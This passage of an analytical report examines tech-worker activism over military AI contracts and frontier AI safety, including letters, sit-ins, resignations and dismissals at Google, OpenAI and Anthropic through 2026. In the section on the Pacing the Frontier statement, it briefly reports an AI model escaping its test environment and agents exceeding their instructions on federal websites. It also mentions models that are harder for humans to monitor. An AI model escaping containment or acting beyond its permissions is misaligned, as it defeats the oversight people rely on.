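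| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a contract to analyse drone footage | Letter with 4,000 signatures; nine engineers refused a related task | 5% | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons | About a dozen resigned | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| KAIST, South Korea, 2018 | No work on autonomous weapons | Boycott by 50 outside researchers | None | The university promised not to develop them | No known penalty | No known breach |
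| Project Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | Openness about a censored Chinese search engine, then its cancellation | Letters, the largest with about 1,400 signatures | 1.5% | Google ended the project | Several resigned | Yes |
| Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling face recognition to police and hosting Palantir | Letter with 500 signatures | Under 0.1% | Amazon halted police use in 2020 but kept Palantir | No known penalty for signing | Amazon extended the halt indefinitely in 2021 |
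| Microsoft, 2018–19 | End work for immigration enforcement and on army headsets | Letters with over 100 signatures each | About 0.1% | Microsoft refused but offered objectors transfers | No known dismissals | Both contracts continued |
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | Cancel a cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins by dozens of staff at two offices | Under 0.1% | Google kept the contract | Police arrested nine; Google dismissed about 50 | No concession |
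| Support for Anthropic's limits, February 2026 | No mass surveillance at home or killing without human oversight | Joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff with nearly 1,000 signatures | Under 0.6% of Google's staff | OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal, then agreed to renegotiate parts | At least one resigned from OpenAI | Unclear |
| Classified work, Google, April 2026 | Refuse it altogether | Letter with over 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | 0.3–0.5% | Google signed the deal within hours | At least four resigned | No concession |

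The shares are rough. Because they are based on each company's whole workforce, they understate support among engineers, especially at Amazon, where most employees worked in warehouses.

### Project Maven

Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google's contract was worth $9 million, about 35 minutes of revenue that year for its parent company, Alphabet. Boag, Suresh and colleagues write in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022) that many people saw the contract as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud contract.

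Google's executives responded to the letter by debating some of its authors in front of the staff, which did not satisfy the objectors. Google also asked nine influential engineers to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all its other machines, which it needed to compete for secret government work. The engineers refused. According to Boag and colleagues, Google did not want to alienate or bypass them, even though it would be at a major disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft without the air gap.

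In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff pressure very probably caused the decision. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told employees that the backlash was terrible for the company. In October Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some required certifications. The nine engineers' refusal may be part of the reason it lacked them.

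Google gave in after only about a dozen employees had resigned over Maven, equal to 0.3% of the number who signed the letter. The company probably feared that many more would follow, and it could avoid that risk by giving up a very small contract.

The Pentagon carried on without Google, and Palantir became Maven's main contractor. Google staff therefore kept their own work out of drone targeting, but those who wanted to stop the targeting itself failed. Google's restraint also didn't last. In December 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI. On 4 February 2025, in a post that Demis Hassabis co-wrote, it published new principles without the ban on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted six years and eight months.

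### Promises and a cancelled search engine

The researchers who boycotted KAIST did not work there, so the university could not fire them, and they gave up only the chance to collaborate with it. KAIST's president denied that the university had ever intended to develop autonomous weapons. If that was true, the boycott led to a public promise but did not stop any work.

American tech workers had won similar promises after the 2016 election. Donald Trump had talked during the campaign about tracking Muslims in a database, and 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build one. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly opposed such a registry. Boag and colleagues counted ten companies that had done so afterwards. The administration did not pursue the registry, but it might have dropped the idea anyway. The promises were easy for the companies to make because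 none had a contract to lose.

Dragonfly was a more substantial victory, because Google was already building the product. After The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) recounts that Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values". Hundreds of employees then publicly demanded that Google cancel the project, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended it.

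Human rights groups also campaigned against Dragonfly, and the US vice-president, Mike Pence, called on Google to stop it, so nobody can say how much of the result the employees would have achieved alone. In the disputes over military contracts, by contrast, the US government was the customer.

### Letters at Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon halted police use of its face recognition software, Rekognition, two years after its employees asked it to. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups called on Amazon to stop selling the software to governments, and employees cited this campaign in their own letter a month later. In June 2020, when tens of millions of people were protesting against the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition business, and a day later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use.

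Boag and colleagues count this as a success for worker organising, but also credit years of academic research and outside campaigning. The letter probably helped make the software controversial, but its 500 signatures from 2018 are unlikely to have moved Amazon in 2020 without the protests. Amazon never met the employees' other main demand, to stop hosting Palantir, whose software immigration authorities used.

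In 2018 Microsoft employees objected to the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and in early 2019 they objected to a contract worth about $480 million to supply the army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2021 the army expanded the headset programme to as much as $21.9 billion.

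Microsoft did make one concession. Its president, Brad Smith, had written in October 2018 that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to other projects. A transfer may be enough for someone who wants only to avoid complicity, but it gives staff no influence over the contract and helps the company by moving likely organisers away from the disputed work.

Comparing Google and Microsoft is useful because both companies faced the same president and newspapers, and much the same labour market. About 5% of Google's staff signed the Maven letter, while roughly 0.1% of Microsoft's staff signed their own protest letter. Google also had far less military business to protect. Either difference could explain why only Google gave in.

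### The sit-ins over Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Nimbus. In April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Some of those dismissed said they had not taken part.

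A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts, according to TIME. A Google spokesperson replied that Nimbus was not aimed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services", and the company kept the contract.

The sit-ins were much more disruptive than the Maven letter but involved far fewer people, so Google could dismiss everyone it held responsible without damaging its business. Nimbus would also have been harder to cancel. Abdalla writes that technology companies have started to sign contracts that bar them from cancelling under pressure from workers. A company bound by such a clause can truthfully tell its employees that giving in would breach the contract.

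Protests against work for Israel had more effect at Microsoft in 2025. That August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Employees had campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft dismissed several of them after they occupied Brad Smith's office. In September the company cut off the unit's access to some services. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which had revealed a specific breach of Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft could act on that breach without giving up its other business in Israel.

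### Support for a competitor's limits

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and gave it until 27 February to comply.

The day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes their appeal to both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Signatures grew from about 225 in The Decoder's early count to nearly 1,000 in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Most of the early signers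 worked at Google. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that workers at Amazon, Microsoft and elsewhere supported similar letters.

The letter directly addressed the problem of competition between labs, because the Pentagon could not play one off against another if every leading lab refused. A joint refusal seemed possible for a few hours. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive publicly agreed with Anthropic's limits. OpenAI then announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline.

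OpenAI said its contract protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

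This partial retreat is the closest thing to a victory in the 2026 disputes. A legal expert told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's later contract, though OpenAI had published only part of its own. Because of the boycott, it is impossible to know how much the employees achieved by themselves.

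In March, AI professionals at both companies signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) notes that they signed in a personal capacity. One of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, even though Google itself had stayed silent.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had asked Dean to sign. He describes the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), which he published after resigning. The campaign began in January, when Homeland Security officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department. It soon became an attempt to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

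Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned. He thought that a few stars drove progress in AI, and that the company could weaken a large group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. So he focused on Dean, a revered figure who helped lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and DeepMind itself.

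Turner collected about 250 signatures from Google's AI staff within a day or two to show Dean that he would have support. Several senior employees also signalled that they would confront the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if Dean did. All of them were waiting for somebody else to go first, which in Granovetter's terms means that nobody in the group had a threshold of zero.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It set out limits on autonomous targeting and mass profiling, along with a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's cloud business would have two seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but Google would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report.

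At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who told him not to expect an answer for months. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google would never sign such a deal.

Turner also looked for help outside the company. At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, an organiser promised a members' poll on a statement supporting Anthropic, but by Turner's account the association never held it.

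He did have some effect on the Pentagon. He recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the court brief, as well as Dean. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported on 18 March that the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, because they feared the company might back out again as it had in 2018. The Maven protest was therefore still influencing the government eight years later, even though Google had since abandoned the pledge that the protesters won.

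Turner would expect a resignation threat from Dean to have won at least one binding limit. The final contract has none, so Turner infers that Dean never made the threat. This is weak evidence. Pichai might have refused even Dean, since Anthropic had just put its business at risk by defying the Pentagon. Turner's broader criticism is more persuasive. Several leaders had promised not to support autonomous weapons, but their pledge did not specify what they would do if their employer made a deal like this one.

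### The deal and the departures

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes," they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google concluded the deal within hours.

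The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Google also has to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. A DeepMind researcher said Google never clearly told its staff about the deal, and some did not know the letter existed.

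Turner left because he could not bring himself to keep working at Google after it signed the Pentagon deal. In July he knew of only one other person who had left because of the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software. Dean left in August, on the same day that Hassabis gave up DeepMind's top job. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected Dean's departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a lab with many other problems.

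Two more researchers resigned publicly in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. He also doubted that Google's oversight was good enough to develop superintelligence safely, so he saw the contract partly as a test of how the company would handle greater dangers.

Sofia Liguori objected to current uses. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to question her role when she learned about Nimbus. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, by combining sick leave with holiday. When she resigned six months later, she sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human".

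Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report. Google told the BBC that it reviewed public-sector contracts consistently and had strict policies against retaliation. One current employee thought that many people who had joined for DeepMind's original mission might leave, but that early-career workers could replace them.

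Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori resigned, a number equal to less than 1% of the people who signed the April letter. That rate is no lower than the one over Maven, so Google's different response in 2026 cannot be due to employees being less willing to resign. But relative to the size of the workforce, the April letter initially had about a fifteenth as many signatures as the Maven letter.

### What the datasets add

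Famous cases can mislead, because newspapers cover victories and mass dismissals more than letters that managers ignore. The Collective Action in Tech archive is meant to be a fuller record. *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action* (Anonymous and Chau) counts 506 actions in the archive between 1969 and 2022.

Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions from the archive that concerned ethics. Of these, 73 (49%) were letters and petitions and only 11 were protest strikes, so the record contains plenty of evidence about making requests but very little about withholding labour. It also contains more evidence about office staff than about other workers, since half of the archive's entries on white-collar workers concern ethics, compared with 9% of those on blue-collar workers.

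Abdalla found 153 worker actions at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers up to March 2025. Working conditions were the most common cause, at 28%, while opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla suggests that companies' crackdowns on protest may explain the decline, but newspapers may also have lost interest.

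JS, a contributor to the archive, noticed a slowdown in actions by white-collar workers as early as 2020. It followed a year in which Google and Amazon fired outspoken employees and hired firms that specialise in opposing unions. JS added that the archive includes only public actions, so organisers might have been working more quietly instead of giving up.

Both collections leave out many actions. Only about 40% of the actions in Abdalla's list and the archive overlap, partly because Abdalla also counted people who acted alone. Neither study includes a success rate, so nobody can use them to estimate the odds that a letter or a strike will work. Abdalla writes that successes have become less frequent. The eight cases in the table fit that claim, but they are a selection of well-known disputes.

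Abdalla also asked a few current and former employees who had taken part in protests to rank tactics. They rated strikes and disruptive protests as the most effective and also the riskiest. They thought resigning in protest achieved much more than resigning quietly, for only slightly more risk. Only five people completed the full ranking, and they were judging their own kind of activism, so the results are closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

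### Belfield's explanation, six years later

In 2020 Belfield attributed the early successes to AI researchers' strong shared culture and their bargaining power. He assessed that power using five factors from labour economics: the employer's products, the legal structure of bargaining, how much production depends on skilled workers, the wider labour market, and workers' commitment to acting together. He thought all but the legal structure favoured AI staff, and he expected the favourable conditions to largely continue.

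Belfield argued that companies selling to the public are more vulnerable to bad publicity than companies such as Palantir, which rely on a few large clients. That argument has held up fairly well. OpenAI reconsidered its Pentagon deal when customers as well as employees objected, while Google attracted less attention and made no concessions.

His expectations about scarce skills have come true only for some workers. Labs still compete for the best researchers, but layoffs have weakened everyone else. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that companies now hope to replace engineers with AI, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists where employees once organised. Sum and colleagues find that retaliation has become more common across the industry. This split between top researchers and other workers makes Turner's focus on a single star understandable, but that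 focus also leaves a campaign dependent on one person's decision.

Belfield was more cautious about culture, warning that newcomers might not share the values of a small academic community and that supporters of closer military ties might become the more united side. That seems to have happened by 2026. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that, in the week after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other AI companies.

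He also suggested that employees could act as a third player whose agreement the government and managers needed before AI companies could take on weapons work. This described the nine engineers in 2018 well, because Google could not offer an air gap until somebody built it. By 2026 the description no longer fit, because Gemini already existed and Google could supply it without most of its researchers' help. Employees can veto work they haven't yet done much more easily than a new use of work they have finished.

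General-purpose models make selective refusal harder in another way. An engineer in 2018 could decline to work on Maven and continue improving Google's other products. Anyone who improves Gemini now also improves the model that the Pentagon uses. One researcher told Nolan that things they had "pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. Staff who don't want the military to use their work may have to stop working on the model altogether, as Liguori did and as DeepMind's union organisers have considered.

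### Competitors, politics and the price of giving in

Google's circumstances changed at least as much as its employees' power did. By the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would achieve little. The government had also become more willing to punish companies that refused. After Anthropic missed the deadline, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The company sued, and the courts have so far disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

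The labour organiser Jane McAlevey, whom Boag and colleagues draw on, wrote that "high concession costs require high power". A minority of workers can win a concession that does their employer little harm, but a more damaging one may require a strike by nearly everyone. Giving up Maven cost Google $9 million and some future business. Rejecting the 2026 deal might have exposed the company to the same treatment as Anthropic. Google's staff could easily have lost in 2026 even if they had been as powerful as in 2018.

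Google can still turn down work that is obviously for weapons. Turner notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, around the time it was preparing to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. A drone contract is a separate project with an obvious use, so Google could drop it without challenging the government's general policy.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a frontier lab could say no to the Pentagon in 2026 and stay in business. It is not evidence that staff pressure works, because Anthropic kept its limits at the wish of its managers. If OpenAI and Google had refused too, the government would have found it much harder to replace all three than to punish one. The staff who signed the joint letter understood this, but they asked their leaders to stand together without saying what the staff would do if the leaders did not.

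## What staff actions over frontier AI safety have achieved

The staff who backed Anthropic's limits in February 2026 made a request of their leaders without threatening to withhold work. Lab employees who fear the technology itself have mostly done the same. Their clearest gains have been in their freedom to speak, and there is much less evidence that they have changed what their companies build.

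### The right to warn

Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May of that year. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he resigned in April, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise within a week of Piper's article, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

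On 4 June, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter set out four principles for AI companies to accept.

| What the signatories asked for | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticising a company over risks, and no loss of earned pay for doing so | OpenAI had already dropped its terms, and Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce its own against safety concerns. A lifelong ban in one Google DeepMind contract was still in force in 2026 |
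| An anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts | Since January 2026, California has required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel |
| A culture of open criticism | Staff criticise their employers more openly, though OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may have discouraged some |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No leading lab is known to have agreed |

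The letter did not cause the first change at OpenAI, which came twelve days earlier. Anthropic said it had begun removing similar clauses on 1 June, three days before the letter. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's reporting deserve most of the credit. The concession was also easy to make, because former employees who speak freely may embarrass a lab but do not delay its next model.

The letter may have had more influence on the law. The California bill that became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act began in January 2025 largely as an attempt to close the gap in whistleblower protection that the letter's signatories had described.

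Looser terms at OpenAI made later warnings less financially risky. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised the two companies when he resigned in September 2026. In early 2024, a researcher who made the same criticisms after signing OpenAI's agreement could have lost shares they had already earned.

### Pacing the Frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July 2026, lab employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement has 1,171 signatories. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

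The signatories asked for tools, such as ways to check whether a rival has really slowed down. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and none of them promised to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Strike organisers therefore cannot count them as likely recruits. If one in ten of the OpenAI signatories were willing to stop work, that would be 39 people, too few to trigger even a strike that required 50.

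The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so staff who signed were not defying their managers. An Anthropic engineer took very little risk by signing something that Amodei had signed.

The statement did help researchers learn what people at rival labs thought. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. These comments would help anyone organising a conditional pledge, because they come from people who might stop if others did.

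The US government's response has been mixed at best. In September, President Trump called the industry's talk of a slowdown a "HOAX", Wright reports. Later that month he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This is the closest either government has come to the international effort that the signatories wanted. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and exchanging warnings does much less than building tools to verify a slowdown would. There is no evidence in the reporting that the statement led to the agreement.

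House members from both parties also wrote to their leaders in September, urging them to pass AI safeguards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) quotes their plea to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". That wording suggests the incidents alarmed them at least as much as any petition did.

The companies did more. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training over the summer after a model escaped its test environment. It paused again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that in late November he and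 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, which explain them better than the statement does. Staff may have made it easier for managers to pause, since a chief executive would be reluctant to stop training if researchers might revolt. But several of the people who could slow the labs had signed the statement, so their later decisions are not evidence that employees persuaded them.

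### What resignations changed

The table lists the best-known resignations connected with safety or harmful use, with what followed each one.

| Who left | Stated objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI, by 2021 | Leaders were neglecting safety | They founded a rival lab |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, from OpenAI, April 2024 | He did not trust OpenAI to act responsibly | OpenAI changed its exit terms |
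| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Leike said products had come before safety | OpenAI dissolved their team, and its board formed a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific | No known change |
| Zoë Hitzig, from OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | No known change |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | A reckless race to superintelligence | Colleagues and politicians took up his warning |
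| David Robinson, from OpenAI, reported October 2026 | Labs need safeguards like those at nuclear plants | No known change |

The departure of Anthropic's founders had by far the largest effect. Wright notes that seven OpenAI employees left because they thought the company was putting market share before safety. The lab they built has published a lot of safety research, but it is also a strong competitor to OpenAI. Someone who thinks the AI race is the main danger, as Shaya Zarkesh came to believe, could reasonably regard their departure as the most harmful safety resignation so far.

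The departures of May 2024 had mixed results. Leike and Sutskever had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term risks there had left by August. This fits the selection argument for staying, although people who had already lost their computing power may have had little influence to give up.

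OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after Leike left. Altman sat on it at first, but in September 2024 it became independent of management and gained the power to delay a release. The departures probably hastened this, because OpenAI needed to reassure people that someone was still in charge of safety. Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, so his resignation moved safety research from one lab to another.

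Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes the resignations of February 2026 as a wave. Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, but he did not name a decision that Anthropic should reverse. Hitzig was more specific. In a New York Times essay, she objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Her complaint was about how the technology was used, and acting on it would have cost OpenAI a source of income. Two co-founders of xAI left within a day of each other the same week, but Entrepreneur cites no safety complaint from either.

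### The response to Coxon

Coxon gave his readers more to act on. In the post that Revkin reprinted, he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more achievable. He asked whether other researchers should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving, but he did not tell them to quit.

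Some of the response clearly resulted from Coxon's post. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and the next day Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so Coxon gave him an occasion to act and an insider to quote, but did not change his position.

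Coxon's influence on the companies is less certain. Within three days, news emerged that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to the warnings and resignations, but also to disclosures about escaping agents. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, and this shortage may have made a pause easier to accept. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the industry after Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, had publicly backed Coxon. Wright points out that both companies nevertheless kept training stronger models.

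The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the boldest claim, crediting Coxon with uniting senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill to let regulators block dangerous models. This is hard to believe because the article appeared four days after he resigned. Senators rarely negotiate a bill like that so quickly, so any such effort had probably begun earlier.

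The same article offers a more plausible explanation for why Coxon had more impact than employees who left earlier. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed what Coxon said within hours, so lawmakers could not easily dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. If this is right, a resignation works best when some colleagues stay and confirm what the person leaving has said. This form of collective action would require only one person to give up a job, while the others take a smaller risk.

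Coxon's resignation also led Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, to invite him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of the major labs, and he confirmed that he would. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, also planned to attend. The council was already considering several AI bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

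One of the bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines the city recovers. This could reduce the financial risk of speaking out, though it would also make it easier to accuse whistleblowers of doing so for money. They would be paid only if the city recovered a fine, so a false report would earn them nothing. But the bill would not help someone like Coxon, whose main complaint was about conduct that was probably legal.

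Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit within a month of Coxon. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he explained his decision in The Atlantic. His proposal for nuclear-style safeguards was more concrete than most, but it attracted much less attention than Coxon's post. Each new warning from departing staff may be less newsworthy than the last.

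Companies sometimes respond to the mere possibility of resignations. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. This pressure may help explain why Brockman dropped his planned donation to a pro-AI political group. Curi adds that executives were also adapting to a wider political backlash and trying to shape new rules in their favour because they now expected some to pass.

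### When nearly everyone threatened to leave

OpenAI's staff have threatened to resign en masse once, and the threat worked in less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a largely new board.

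The OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in November 2023 wanted Sam Altman back as chief executive and were not refusing work over safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. If anything, the threat weakened a safeguard, because it made it clear that the staff could overrule the directors if they dismissed the chief executive. The directors owed their duty to a charity's mission, not to investors, and their power of dismissal was supposed to protect that mission.

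The episode is strong evidence that a lab cannot survive losing nearly all its employees. It also shows that a threat to quit can spread quickly when people can see their colleagues signing, and that if enough people sign, they may all be able to stay. However, Altman's supporters had several advantages that researchers making a safety demand would lack.

Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave, so signing was not very risky. Staff also had a financial reason to sign, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The company's main investors and most of its managers supported the employees. A few directors could grant the demand quickly, without delaying any products.

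If researchers threatened to leave unless their lab stopped training stronger models, meeting their demand could sharply reduce the value of everyone's shares, so investors and managers would probably oppose them. A rival lab might hire them all, but they would then be building the same technology there.

The share of staff who signed also differed greatly. In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed a threat to resign. The 394 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were probably less than a tenth of the company's staff, which numbered several thousand by 2026, and the statement contained no threat. Support was presumably higher among researchers, whose absence would matter most. Even so, the events of 2023 suggest how much power a united staff would have, but don't show how likely staff are to unite over safety.

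### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. None had refused work. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

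OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not publish specific allegations.

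The three researchers responded in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was making up its rules for such an unusual investigation as it went along. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to The Information, which had published an article about a type of model that is harder to monitor.

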